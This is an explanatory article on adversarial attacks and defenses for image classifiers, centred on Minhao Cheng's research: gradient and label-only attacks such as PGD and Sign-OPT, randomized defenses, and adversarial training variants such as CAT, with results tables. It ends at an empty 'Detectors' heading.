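# Minhao Cheng on which defenses against adversarial attacks work

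## Adversarial examples, and how a defense is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The usual illustration is a pair of bagel photographs that look identical to a person. An image classifier labels one of them "piano" because an attacker has changed its pixel values by amounts too small to see. Researchers first described the problem in 2013 and 2014. It affects most neural networks in practical use, as well as older models such as logistic regression and decision trees.

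A defense is any way of building or training a model so that such changes stop working. Many exist, but their record is poor. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, a survey for statisticians, that defenses tend to look excellent when they first appear, but that newer attacks very often beat them soon afterwards. They conclude that defense methods "cannot be blindly trusted".

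Minhao Cheng, the second of that survey's four authors, has worked on both attacks and defenses. Penn State's staff directory page, *Minhao Cheng*, lists a 2021 doctorate in computer science from UCLA and a current post as assistant professor. Between the two, Cheng was an assistant professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Cheng's recorded views are mostly in papers. ML Anthology's publication list, *Cheng, Minhao*, has 40 entries from 2018 to 2026, and all of them have co-authors, so their claims can't be attributed to Cheng alone. The sources by Cheng alone are the UCLA dissertation, *On the Robustness of Neural Network*, and slides from seminars and from a graduate course Cheng taught at HKUST in 2023. The slides are terse, and Cheng adapted some of them from other people's tutorials.

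### Definitions

A classifier gives every possible label a score, and its prediction is the label with the highest one. Write $f_i(x)$ for the score of label $i$ on input $x$, and $x_0$ for the original input. Cheng, in *COMP6211I*, the slides for the HKUST course, defines an adversarial example as an $x$ that is close to $x_0$ and for which

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x) \neq \arg\max_i f_i(x_0).$$

An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the prediction to any other label. A targeted attack has to produce the label the attacker chose. For example, an attack meant to make a model classify a bagel as a piano fails if the model classifies it as a doughnut.

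The most common measure of closeness in this work is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a limit, ε, called the perturbation budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 256 and ε is 8, the budget is 8/256, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another common measure, the ℓ2 distance, combines the squared changes across the whole image, so the attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less.

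Neither measure matches human perception well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ∞ distance but no visible difference. Real attackers may not stay within a budget either. Cheng's lecture includes a 2019 news report about stickers that fooled Tesla's Autopilot, and a sticker changes a small area a lot. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attacks based on such distances may be unrealistic, and mention attempts to replace the distances, including perturbation sets learned from human perception. Most published results still use a fixed budget because it allows defenses to be compared on the same test.

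Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A model can do very well on clean inputs and very badly on altered ones. Cheng summarizes this as "Accuracy ≠ Robustness" in *Towards Automated and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, talk slides from the HKUST years.

Ideally, robust accuracy would count the images for which no change within the budget fools the model. But a small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with ε at 8 each can take up to 17 settings, which gives too many combinations to try. Testers instead run a stated attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. If the attack fools the model on an image, the model is not robust on that image. If the attack fails, there may be no change that works, or the attack may have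 searched badly. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure.

A certified defense instead comes with a proof that no change within a given budget alters the prediction, which gives a lower bound on robustness. In the *COMP6211I* slides on verification, Cheng stresses that failing to break a model does not verify it, because "Many heuristic defense was broken under stronger attacks".

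### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. A real attacker may well know less, but the assumption is sensible for a test because a defense that relies on secrecy may stop working if its design leaks. Knowing the weights lets the attacker compute a gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel's value would push the model towards a mistake or away from one, and how strongly.

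A score-only attacker sees the number that the model gives each label and nothing of its insides. The gradient is then unavailable but can be estimated. ZOO, an attack from 2017, nudges one pixel value up and down by a small amount $h$ and looks at the difference in the score:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{(i)}} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is a vector with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. That takes two queries per pixel value, so a full gradient for the 32-by-32 color image costs 6,144 queries, all for a single step. Later attacks economize by nudging the whole image in random directions and averaging the results.

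The label-only attacker has even less information, just the model's final answer, and Cheng's slides call this the "more practical setting for attacker". An attacker who cannot query the model at all would want a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the model when added to almost any image. Computing one requires a model to practice on. The method in Cheng's lecture goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, the method adds the smallest extra change that would succeed there, then trims the pattern back to the budget.

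### FGSM and PGD

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low score. A white-box attack turns this around. It leaves the weights $\theta$ alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss, within the budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_0 + \delta, y_0),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $y_0$ the correct label.

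The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss at the original image and moves every pixel value by the same amount, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. An ℓ∞ budget allows every pixel to move equally far, so there is no reason to move a pixel less when it has a weaker effect on the loss.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats that step and recomputes the gradient each time:

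$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left\{x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right),\ x_0\right\}.$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image as it now stands. The step size $\alpha$ says how far each pixel value moves per step. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ enforces the budget: if a value has drifted more than ε from where it was in the original $x_0$, the projection pulls it back to the limit. (The name says "descent", though the attack climbs the loss.)

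Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that works. The C&W attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017, minimizes

$$\|x - x_0\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left\{f_{y_0}(x) - \max_{i \neq y_0} f_i(x),\ 0\right\}.$$

The first term is the size of the change. The second is the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds the next highest score, and it drops to zero once another label's score catches up. The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the distortion small and making the attack succeed. The attack produces a distance for each image, and a model is more robust if these distances are larger.

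Li and colleagues applied PGD to a model simple enough to check by hand. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 12,665 images from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and tested it on 2,115 others. The model multiplies each of an image's 784 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and picks the label based on the sign of the total. Without an attack, it made one mistake (99.95% accuracy). After 40 steps of PGD with a step size of 1 and a budget of 8 on the 256-point scale, it made 572 (72.96% accuracy). The altered digits look almost exactly like the originals.

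The gradient here is

$$-\frac{y}{1 + \exp(y\, w^{T} x)}\, w,$$

with $w$ the weights and $y$ equal to −1 for a zero and 1 for a one. The fraction changes as the image changes, but its sign does not, so every step pushes each pixel the same way: against the sign of its weight if the image is a one, and with it if the image is a zero. After eight steps the attack has used up its budget, and the remaining 32 do nothing. One FGSM step of size 8 would have arrived at the same place. Because the total is a plain weighted sum, that place is also the worst one available, and so, rounding errors aside, 72.96% is the model's true robust accuracy at this budget and no cleverer attack could lower it. With deep networks nobody gets this assurance so cheaply. Their gradients point in different directions at different places, and where an attack ends up depends on how it searched.

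### The same network under different attacks

Li and colleagues also ran both attacks on two neural networks with no defense. One classifies MNIST digits, and the other, a standard design called VGG-16, sorts the small color photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. The figures are the accuracy that remained under attack.

| Network and attack | No attack | Smallest ε | Middle ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
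| MNIST (ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3), FGSM | 98.58% | 75.98% | 17.66% | 2.63% |
| MNIST, PGD | 98.58% | 69.42% | 6.47% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.01, 0.02, 0.03), FGSM | 93.34% | 56.46% | 50.85% | 47.61% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 93.34% | 5.71% | 0.12% | 0.01% |

At ε = 0.03, the CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 4,761 of the 10,000 test images under FGSM but only one under PGD. A test with FGSM alone would have made the network look half robust, when it has no protection. The same test would have been less likely to mislead on the digit network, because at the largest perturbation budget FGSM lowers that network's accuracy nearly as much as PGD does.

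On CIFAR-10, tripling FGSM's budget lowers the network's accuracy by only about nine more points. An attacker with a larger budget can do everything that one with a smaller budget can, so a competent attack should keep lowering accuracy until little is left. FGSM stalls at about half, probably because it uses its budget badly. It takes its direction from the gradient at the original image, and that direction is probably no longer the right one by the end of a long step.

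Score-only attacks differ from one another just as widely. On 300 random MNIST test images, 500 iterations of ZOO reduced accuracy from 99.33% to 99.00%, a loss of one image. Square attack, which makes random changes and needs no gradient estimate, reduced it to 16.67% in the same number of iterations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 76.67% after ZOO and 54.33% after Square attack. The exact gaps are unreliable because the sample is small and equal iterations do not mean equal budgets. But PGD can reduce the MNIST network's accuracy to 0.02%, so the 99% under ZOO reflects ZOO's weakness at that setting and is not evidence that the network is robust.

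One remedy is to run several different kinds of attack and count an image as a success only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, combines two extensions of PGD with other kinds of attack. It needs no tuning, so researchers can't accidentally or deliberately inflate a model's score by tuning the attack badly. The measured accuracy is still an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack.

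### Training against an attack

The same maximization is also the core of a defense. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in 2018, replaces the usual goal of a low loss on the training images with a low loss on the worst versions of them:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner problem, the maximum, is the attacker's: given the current weights, find the change to this image that hurts most. The outer problem belongs to the defender, who looks for weights that keep the loss low even so. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images the training program runs PGD against the network as it stands, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels. The next batch needs a fresh attack, because the weights have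 moved.

For logistic regression the inner problem has an exact answer. The worst perturbation shifts the weighted sum by ε times the total size of the weights, so (ignoring the limits on pixel values) the objective becomes

$$\min_{w} \sum_i \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-y_i\, w^{T} x_i + \epsilon \|w\|_1\right)\right).$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training now treats every image as closer to the wrong side than it is, and larger weights increase this penalty.

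A deep network has no such formula for the maximum. Cheng's seminar slides, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, list this among the method's limitations as "attack dependency", because training has to rely on whatever an attack can find, which takes several extra passes through the network for every update. Ten PGD steps take ten extra passes. A poor attack also distorts training in the same way that it distorts a test. The loss comes out low because the search missed the worst cases, and the weights then adapt to the cases it found.

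## 2018–2020: defenses that hide gradients, and attacks that need only a label

Adversarial training is slow because it runs an attack at every update. Random Self-Ensemble, a defense that Cheng helped develop, uses random noise instead. Liu, Cheng and colleagues described it in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), which appeared at ECCV, a computer vision conference, in 2018. They put a "noise layer" before each convolution layer (a layer that scans for small patterns) in an image classifier. The noise layer adds fresh random numbers, drawn from a bell curve around zero, to its input.

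The noise is on during training, so the network learns weights that work in spite of it. It stays on afterwards. The network processes each image $n$ times with different noise, adds up the scores, and picks the label with the highest total:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_i \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_i(x;\, \eta_j),$$

where $\eta_j$ is the noise in pass $j$. Liu and colleagues used 50 passes, though they found 10 good enough. Adding noise only at test time, to a network trained without it, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 20% before anyone attacked.

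They argued that this should make a network robust because noise disturbs the gradient that an attacker computes, and because training with noise penalizes networks whose loss changes sharply when the input changes slightly. Only lower sensitivity to the input would also hinder attackers who don't rely on the gradient. The mathematical argument that training with noise lowers sensitivity is loose, because it assumes very small noise and the term it isolates measures how the loss curves, not how steeply it rises.

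The main test used the C&W attack on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy under attack for five values of C&W's constant $c$, where a larger $c$ means a stronger attack.

| Defense (accuracy by value of $c$) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Self-Ensemble | 90.00% | 86.06% | 79.44% | 67.19% | 34.75% |
| Noisy training images and a modified activation | 75.06% | 47.93% | 30.94% | 20.69% | 13.50% |
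| Defensive distillation (training on another network's scores) | 49.88% | 17.69% | 4.56% | 3.13% | 1.44% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 27.00% | 9.81% | 4.13% | 3.69% | 1.44% |
| None | 30.38% | 8.93% | 5.06% | 3.56% | 2.19% |

The undefended network had a clean accuracy of about 92%. Random Self-Ensemble still scored 90.00% under the weakest attack, so the noise presumably lowered this network's accuracy by no more than about two points. More noise lowers accuracy further, and Li and colleagues, Cheng among them, later described the loss as "non-negligible". The table leaves out the strongest competitor, Madry's PGD training. Liu and colleagues compared it with their method separately and found Madry's slightly better, though it took about ten times as long to train.

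### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, that is, on designs that left the attacker without a useful gradient. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

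Some of these defenses shatter the gradient with an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.67 produces the same row, so the gradient is zero even though a larger change would flip a digit. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defense by running the real encoding forwards but computing the gradient through a similar smooth function. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an ε of 0.031, down from the 50% originally reported.

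The creators had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack and adapted to it.

Randomized defenses produce stochastic gradients. A gradient computed from one random draw suits that draw and may be useless for the next. The remedy is to average over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

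$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[f(x;\eta)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\nabla_x f(x;\eta)\right].$$

One defense switched off neurons at random, but an attack that averaged ten random draws per step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its creators' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they had called an attack over more random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the accuracy to 0% here too.

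Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defense runs a long computation to clean up an image before classifying it. The attacker can avoid computing a gradient through the cleaning step by searching only among images that the step would leave unchanged. A simpler attack that sometimes works is to compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. Athalye and colleagues did this to PixelDefend, a defense of this type, and its accuracy dropped to 9% from a reported 46%. Their attack on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST.

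The two defenses that held up both train on adversarial examples. Madry's method was the best of the nine on CIFAR-10, but it kept only 47% accuracy at an ε of 0.031. The other, a variant called cascade adversarial training, kept 15% at about half that ε, which was roughly the accuracy its creators had claimed.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defense is hiding its gradients: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. An attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image, so if it fails, the attack is at fault.

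### Random Self-Ensemble and averaging

Random Self-Ensemble was not one of the nine defenses, but it resembles the two randomized ones whose accuracy fell to zero. Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows about the randomization, and changed the C&W objective to match, following a method that Athalye and Carlini had proposed for attacking ensembles. The accuracies in the table above therefore reflect an attack that tried to get around the noise. This is better evidence than the resizing defense originally had. But Liu and colleagues were testing their own defense, and the strength of their test depends on how many draws the attack averaged at each step.

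Their argument about ZOO, the score-only attack, is weaker. ZOO estimates a slope by subtracting two scores and dividing by a tiny step. With Random Self-Ensemble, the two scores contain different noise, and the division magnifies the difference, so Liu and colleagues concluded that "ZOO will not even converge". But an attacker can average out the noise by repeating the queries. This gives the slope of the average score, and the defense classifies with that average. Halving the error takes four times as many queries, which slows the attack. Athalye and colleagues argue, however, that a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

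A follow-up defense, *Adv-BNN* (2018), short for adversarial Bayesian neural network, makes the network's weights random and adversarially trains them against PGD. The paper reports significant improvements over both Random Self-Ensemble and adversarial training alone. It also says the purpose of earlier randomized defenses was "to hide gradient information from attackers", which Athalye and colleagues had warned about.

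### OPT-attack

Hiding a model's gradient cannot mislead an attack that never uses it. Cheng makes this case for label-only attacks in the course slides and recommends them for "discrete and complex models", with quantization, projection and detection as examples. Quantization rounds values to a few levels, as thermometer encoding does, and projection cleans up an image with a generative model.

Attacking a model using only its labels is difficult because nudging a pixel almost always leaves the label the same, so the attacker has no slope to follow. The first practical solution, Boundary attack from 2017, starts from an image the model already gets wrong and takes random steps towards the original, keeping those that leave the image misclassified. It uses a great many queries and is not guaranteed to converge.

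Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the random walk with a quantity that does vary smoothly in most cases. Pick a direction $\theta$ (a direction here, not the network's weights) and ask how far the image must move that way before its label changes:

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : \hat{y}\left(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y_0\right\}.$$

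The attack, called OPT-attack, looks for the direction with the smallest $g$. For example, suppose the original point is (0,0) and the model's label changes when $x_1 + 2x_2$ exceeds 2. Along (1,0), the label changes at a distance of 2, so $g$ is 2. Along (0,1), $g$ is 1. The best direction is (1,2), which is perpendicular to the boundary and has a $g$ of 0.894.

The attacker doesn't know the formula but can measure $g$ by binary search. Suppose the label along (1,0) is unchanged at distance 0 and changed at 3. A query at 1.5 returns the old label, one at 2.25 returns the new label, one at 1.875 returns the old, and one at 2.0625 returns the new. These four queries place the boundary between 1.875 and 2.0625, and each further query halves the gap.

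To improve the direction, the attacker tilts it slightly at random and measures again. With $u$ a random vector and $\beta$ a small number, the estimated gradient of $g$ is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\, u.$$

This is a gradient of the distance, which exists even where the model has none. Cheng and colleagues averaged the estimate over 20 random tilts, moved $\theta$ in the opposite direction, and repeated. They proved that, if $g$ is smooth, the method approaches a direction that small tilts barely improve, though it may not be the best direction overall.

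### Sign-OPT

Most of OPT-attack's queries go on binary searches, one for every tilt. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, a paper for ICLR 2020, avoid nearly all of them by asking only whether a tilt makes $g$ larger or smaller. One query answers that. The attacker steps along the tilted direction by exactly the old distance and checks the label:

$$\mathrm{sign}\left(g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)\right) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \hat{y}\left(x_0 + g(\theta)\frac{\theta + \beta u}{\|\theta + \beta u\|}\right) = y_0, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

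In the example, tilting the direction from (1,0) to (1,0.1) and stepping a distance of 2 leads to about (1.99, 0.20). There $x_1 + 2x_2$ is about 2.39, so the label has changed and the boundary must be less than 2 away in that direction. OPT-attack would then measure the new distance, 1.67, but Sign-OPT skips that measurement. Tilting to (1,−0.1) instead leads to about (1.99, −0.20), where the label is unchanged, so the boundary is more than 2 away.

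Sign-OPT collects 200 such answers, adds up the random vectors, each multiplied by its sign, and moves $\theta$ in the direction opposite to the sum. It then runs a binary search to measure the new distance. Each answer is cruder than OPT-attack's, but the attacker can collect far more of them with the same number of queries.

### Queries and distortions

In the 2018 experiments, which used 100 images per dataset, OPT-attack reached an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.049 on MNIST with 51,683 queries per image, while Boundary attack reached 1.109 with 143,357. The results were closer on CIFAR-10, where OPT-attack reached 0.163 with 77,327 queries and Boundary attack reached 0.158 with 123,879. OPT-attack had no clear advantage in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where it ended with slightly larger distortions.

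Sign-OPT made a bigger difference. The table below shows its untargeted results on 100 images per dataset, including ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each cell lists the average distortion, then the share of images on which the attack succeeded within a distortion limit of 1.5 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet.

| Attack | MNIST, 14,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 12,000 queries | ImageNet, 160,000 queries |
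|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 2.13; 16.3% | 0.78; 29.2% | 4.62; 41.6% |
| OPT-attack | 1.76; 36% | 0.33; 61% | 4.27; 34% |
| Sign-OPT | 1.09; 94% | 0.13; 95% | 1.21; 90% |
| C&W (white-box, no query count) | 0.88; 99% | 0.25; 85% | 1.51; 80% |

On two of the datasets, Sign-OPT did better with labels alone than C&W did with full access to the network. This is one of the symptoms of obfuscated gradients listed above, but these networks have no defense. On CIFAR-10, the more likely cause is that C&W was poorly tuned. When Cheng and colleagues tuned $c$ separately for each image in the 2018 experiments, C&W reached 0.10 on a network of the same design. A tester should check the white-box attack before blaming the defense.

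Neither paper reports an attack on a defended network. The closest experiment uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which classify through a long series of yes-or-no splits and so have no gradient to compute, even for someone who can see the whole model. The trees had 98.09% clean accuracy on MNIST. Cheng and colleagues could still change the trees' predictions with an average distortion of 0.61 after about 5,000 queries and 0.55 after about 32,000, less than the roughly 1.0 that the neural network had required.

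### What success and failure prove

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that none exists. So a single adversarial example within the budget refutes a claim of robustness on that image, even if the attacker saw only labels, and anyone can check the example with another query. Randomized models need a stricter rule because they can get an image wrong by chance. For the two randomized ICLR defenses, Athalye and colleagues also tried counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still below 10% for one defense and 0.0% for the other.

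An attack's failure proves much less than its success, partly because the result depends on the number of queries. On ImageNet, Sign-OPT succeeded within the distortion limit on 8% of images after 4,000 queries per image and on 90% after 160,000. Both figures are for the same undefended network, so a tester who stopped at 4,000 queries would have recorded 92% of the images as safe. The result also depends on which attack is used. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, guided a label-only search with a substitute model that the attacker can inspect. At 100 and 250 queries, their success rate was about five times that of the attacks they compared it with. Researchers are still reducing the number of queries needed. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), for example,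 speeds up the search for a good direction.

Real services often limit queries, and Li and colleagues expect many label-only attacks to fail against them for that reason. Such a limit may protect a service, but the model itself is still just as easy to fool, and an attacker with a copy of the model can ignore the limit.

Defenses like Random Self-Ensemble pose a separate problem because their labels are random. Binary search assumes that the same query always gets the same answer, and one wrong answer sends it into the wrong half of the interval. Sign-OPT's single query is even more vulnerable because it tests a point almost exactly on the boundary, where a noisy model's answer is nearly random. The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If each answer is right 70% of the time, eleven repeats raise that to 92%, but the attack then needs eleven times as many queries.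 If Sign-OPT fails against a randomized defense, the noise may simply have disrupted the search, so a white-box attack that averages over the noise is a better test.

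## 2020–2023: adversarial training against randomization, projection and detection

Adversarial training had the best record against the 2018 attacks, and Cheng's papers from 2020 build on it. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, call it "one of the most effective" ways to make neural networks robust. They list several alternatives, including Cheng's own Random Self-Ensemble, and write that some of these, which they don't name, only obfuscated gradients, while adversarial training still held up against different kinds of attack. Later that year, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, described adversarial training as "one of the most reliable approaches".

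An independent benchmark supports them. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers, one of which used Random Self-Ensemble. The adversarially trained networks were the most robust, even against some kinds of attack they had not trained on. Randomized defenses did comparatively well against query-based attacks, probably because noise disrupts the search. Dong and colleagues also found that the ranking of two defenses can reverse when the budget or the number of attack steps changes, so a comparison at a single setting is weak evidence of which is more robust.

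### Customized Adversarial Training

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every image. Customized Adversarial Training (CAT) gives each image its own budget, because some images are closer than others to the boundary between two classes.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups of points in a plane, each with a margin of 1.75 from the line that separates them. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 finds nearly the right line. With a budget of 4, an attacker can push points from one group far into the other, so no line classifies all the altered points correctly. Training then leaves some points open to attack to protect the rest, which puts the line in the wrong place.

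Similarly, a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01 had a robust accuracy of 69.79% at that budget. One trained with a budget of 0.03 had only 66.04% at 0.01, although both scored above 99% on their training images.

Cheng and colleagues also object to the labels used in ordinary adversarial training, which push the network towards full confidence in the correct class however far the attack has moved the image. If an attack moves an image exactly onto the boundary between two classes, a good classifier should give each class a probability of 50%.

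In CAT, every image starts with a budget of zero. Each time the image comes up in training, the program attacks it with a budget 0.005 larger than its current one. If the attack fails, the image keeps the larger budget, up to a maximum of 8/255. If it succeeds, the budget stays where it was (a later version resets it to zero). The network trains on the altered image in either case, so the adjustment costs almost nothing extra. CAT then softens the label in proportion to the budget:

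$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\epsilon_i)\, y_i + c\,\epsilon_i \cdot \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\mathbf{1}).$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the budget of image $i$, and $y_i$ is a list with a one for the correct label and zeros elsewhere. The Dirichlet term is a list of random shares that add up to one. Cheng and colleagues set $c$ to 10. At the maximum budget, the correct label therefore gets 69% plus its random share of the rest, or about 72% on average with ten classes. At a budget of zero, the correct label keeps 100%.

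### Testing CAT

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 for Wide ResNet, a large network. The second row gives the best earlier figure in each column, and the figures in that row come from more than one method.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| Best earlier figure | 91.34% | 58.56% | 56.80% |
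| CAT, usual loss | 93.48% | 73.38% | 61.88% |
| CAT, mixed loss | 89.61% | 73.16% | 71.67% |

The paper's introduction reports accuracies of 73% under PGD, 71% under C&W and 93.48% on clean data, but no single network achieved all three. The mixed loss includes a term like the one in the C&W attack, which Cheng and colleagues added because networks trained with softened labels tend to do better against PGD than against C&W.

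That tendency is a reason to doubt the PGD figures. PGD is usually set up to increase a loss that depends only on the probability of the correct label. Suppose one altered image leaves the correct label at 40%, with two wrong labels at 35% and 25%. Another leaves the correct label at 45% and a single wrong label at 55%. PGD favors the first because its loss is higher, but the network misclassifies only the second. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this kind of failure a "gradient trap". The C&W loss is less prone to this failure because it measures the correct label's lead over the strongest wrong label.

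In the version of *CAT* that Cheng, Lei and colleagues published at IJCAI, an AI conference, in 2022, a VGG-16 network kept 75.17% accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps and 20 restarts, but only 50.08% under C&W with the same settings. Ordinary adversarial training kept 36.12% and 36.80%, respectively. CAT still led by about 14 points when comparing each method's lower figure, but the PGD result had overstated its accuracy by 25 points.

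Cheng and colleagues also checked for obfuscated gradients by testing the Wide ResNet trained with CAT on adversarial examples made on undefended networks. It classified 88.66% of them correctly. The test is too easy to provide more than weak evidence, since ordinary adversarial training scored 85.84% on it but only about 50% under white-box attacks.

Xia and colleagues retrained VGG-16 with five methods, including CAT, and tested the networks at a smaller budget of 0.024. Under ordinary PGD, CAT had 62.7% accuracy and ordinary adversarial training 62.3%. When they counted only images that the network classified correctly under every ℓ∞ attack, which used 22 different losses, CAT fell to 56.4% and ordinary adversarial training to 56.5%. CAT was no longer more robust, though its clean accuracy was still nearly seven points higher. The retrained network may differ from the original, partly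 because it trained for 80 passes through the data instead of at least 180.

### AutoAttack and voting networks

AutoAttack would be a fairer test because one of its two extensions of PGD uses a different loss. Neither version of the CAT paper reports an AutoAttack result, and no one else seems to have published one. Devvrit and colleagues ran a version of AutoAttack on seven other adversarially trained networks. They kept only the two PGD extensions because the other attacks found just one more adversarial example in a sample of 1,000 images. The networks' accuracies on CIFAR-10 ranged from 46.94% to 57.6%.

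These networks lost little accuracy under a stronger test than PGD. Ordinary adversarial training fell from 49.1% under PGD to 46.94%. TRADES, a variant with a separate loss for unaltered images, fell from 55.7% to 54.08%, and MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images, fell from 57.9% to 54.86%. Drops of two or three points support the description of adversarial training as reliable much better than CAT's headline figures do.

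Devvrit and colleagues then combined three networks by majority vote. A vote has no gradient, so they had to adapt their attack. The usual workaround is to attack the sum of the networks' scores, and with AutoAttack this left one trio at 65.22% accuracy. Their method attacks whichever network is closest to misclassifying the input and switches when another becomes closer. It reduced the same trio's accuracy to 57.32%. The best trio kept 59.84%, about two points more than its strongest member alone.

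Cheng and his co-authors wrote in the voting paper that their result beat every existing defense trained without additional data. That cannot be true if CAT's 71% under C&W counts. The paper doesn't explain why it leaves out CAT, even though three of CAT's five authors, including Cheng, co-wrote it. For comparison, it cites a public AutoAttack ranking from late 2020, in which the best available network trained without additional data had 56.17%. CAT's figures would have been a huge advance on that, but they remain unconfirmed.

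*Self-Progressing Robust Training* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) raises the same doubt. Its method, SPROUT, replaced the attack during training with softened labels that adjust as the network learns, random noise, and blended pairs of images. A VGG-16 network trained this way kept 57.9% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD, against 36.01% with ordinary adversarial training, and training was about five times faster. But with the adjustable labels alone, accuracy was 29.64% after 20 steps and 9.77% after 100, so much of the labels' apparent benefit came from stopping the attack early.

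### Randomization and projection

The 2021 survey by Li and colleagues finds that other defenses do well in direct comparisons with adversarial training. Random Self-Ensemble performed about the same as Madry's adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Randomized smoothing, which also adds noise, and TRADES were the two best methods across MNIST and CIFAR-10. TRADES did best against strong attacks on CIFAR-10.

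The survey's example of projection is ER-Classifier, which all of the survey's four authors except Cheng had helped develop. It compresses each image to a short list of numbers and classifies the list. During training, a second network pushes these lists towards a chosen statistical distribution, in the hope that the compression will discard an attacker's changes. ER-Classifier had the highest accuracy when there was no attack. Its creators had reported that combining it with adversarial training beat both Madry's method and TRADES.

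However, the comparison used only PGD. Li and colleagues don't say whether they averaged over the noise when they attacked the randomized defenses, or whether they adapted the attack to ER-Classifier. On MNIST, randomized smoothing became more accurate when the attack budget rose from 0 to 0.05. That looks wrong for a strong attack, because a larger budget should never make a competent attack less effective, apart from chance variation. Li and colleagues warn against blind trust in defenses, and the same caution applies to their own chart. They suggest that researchers define robustness formally and give each defense a score, or several scores for different types of attack.

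### Detectors

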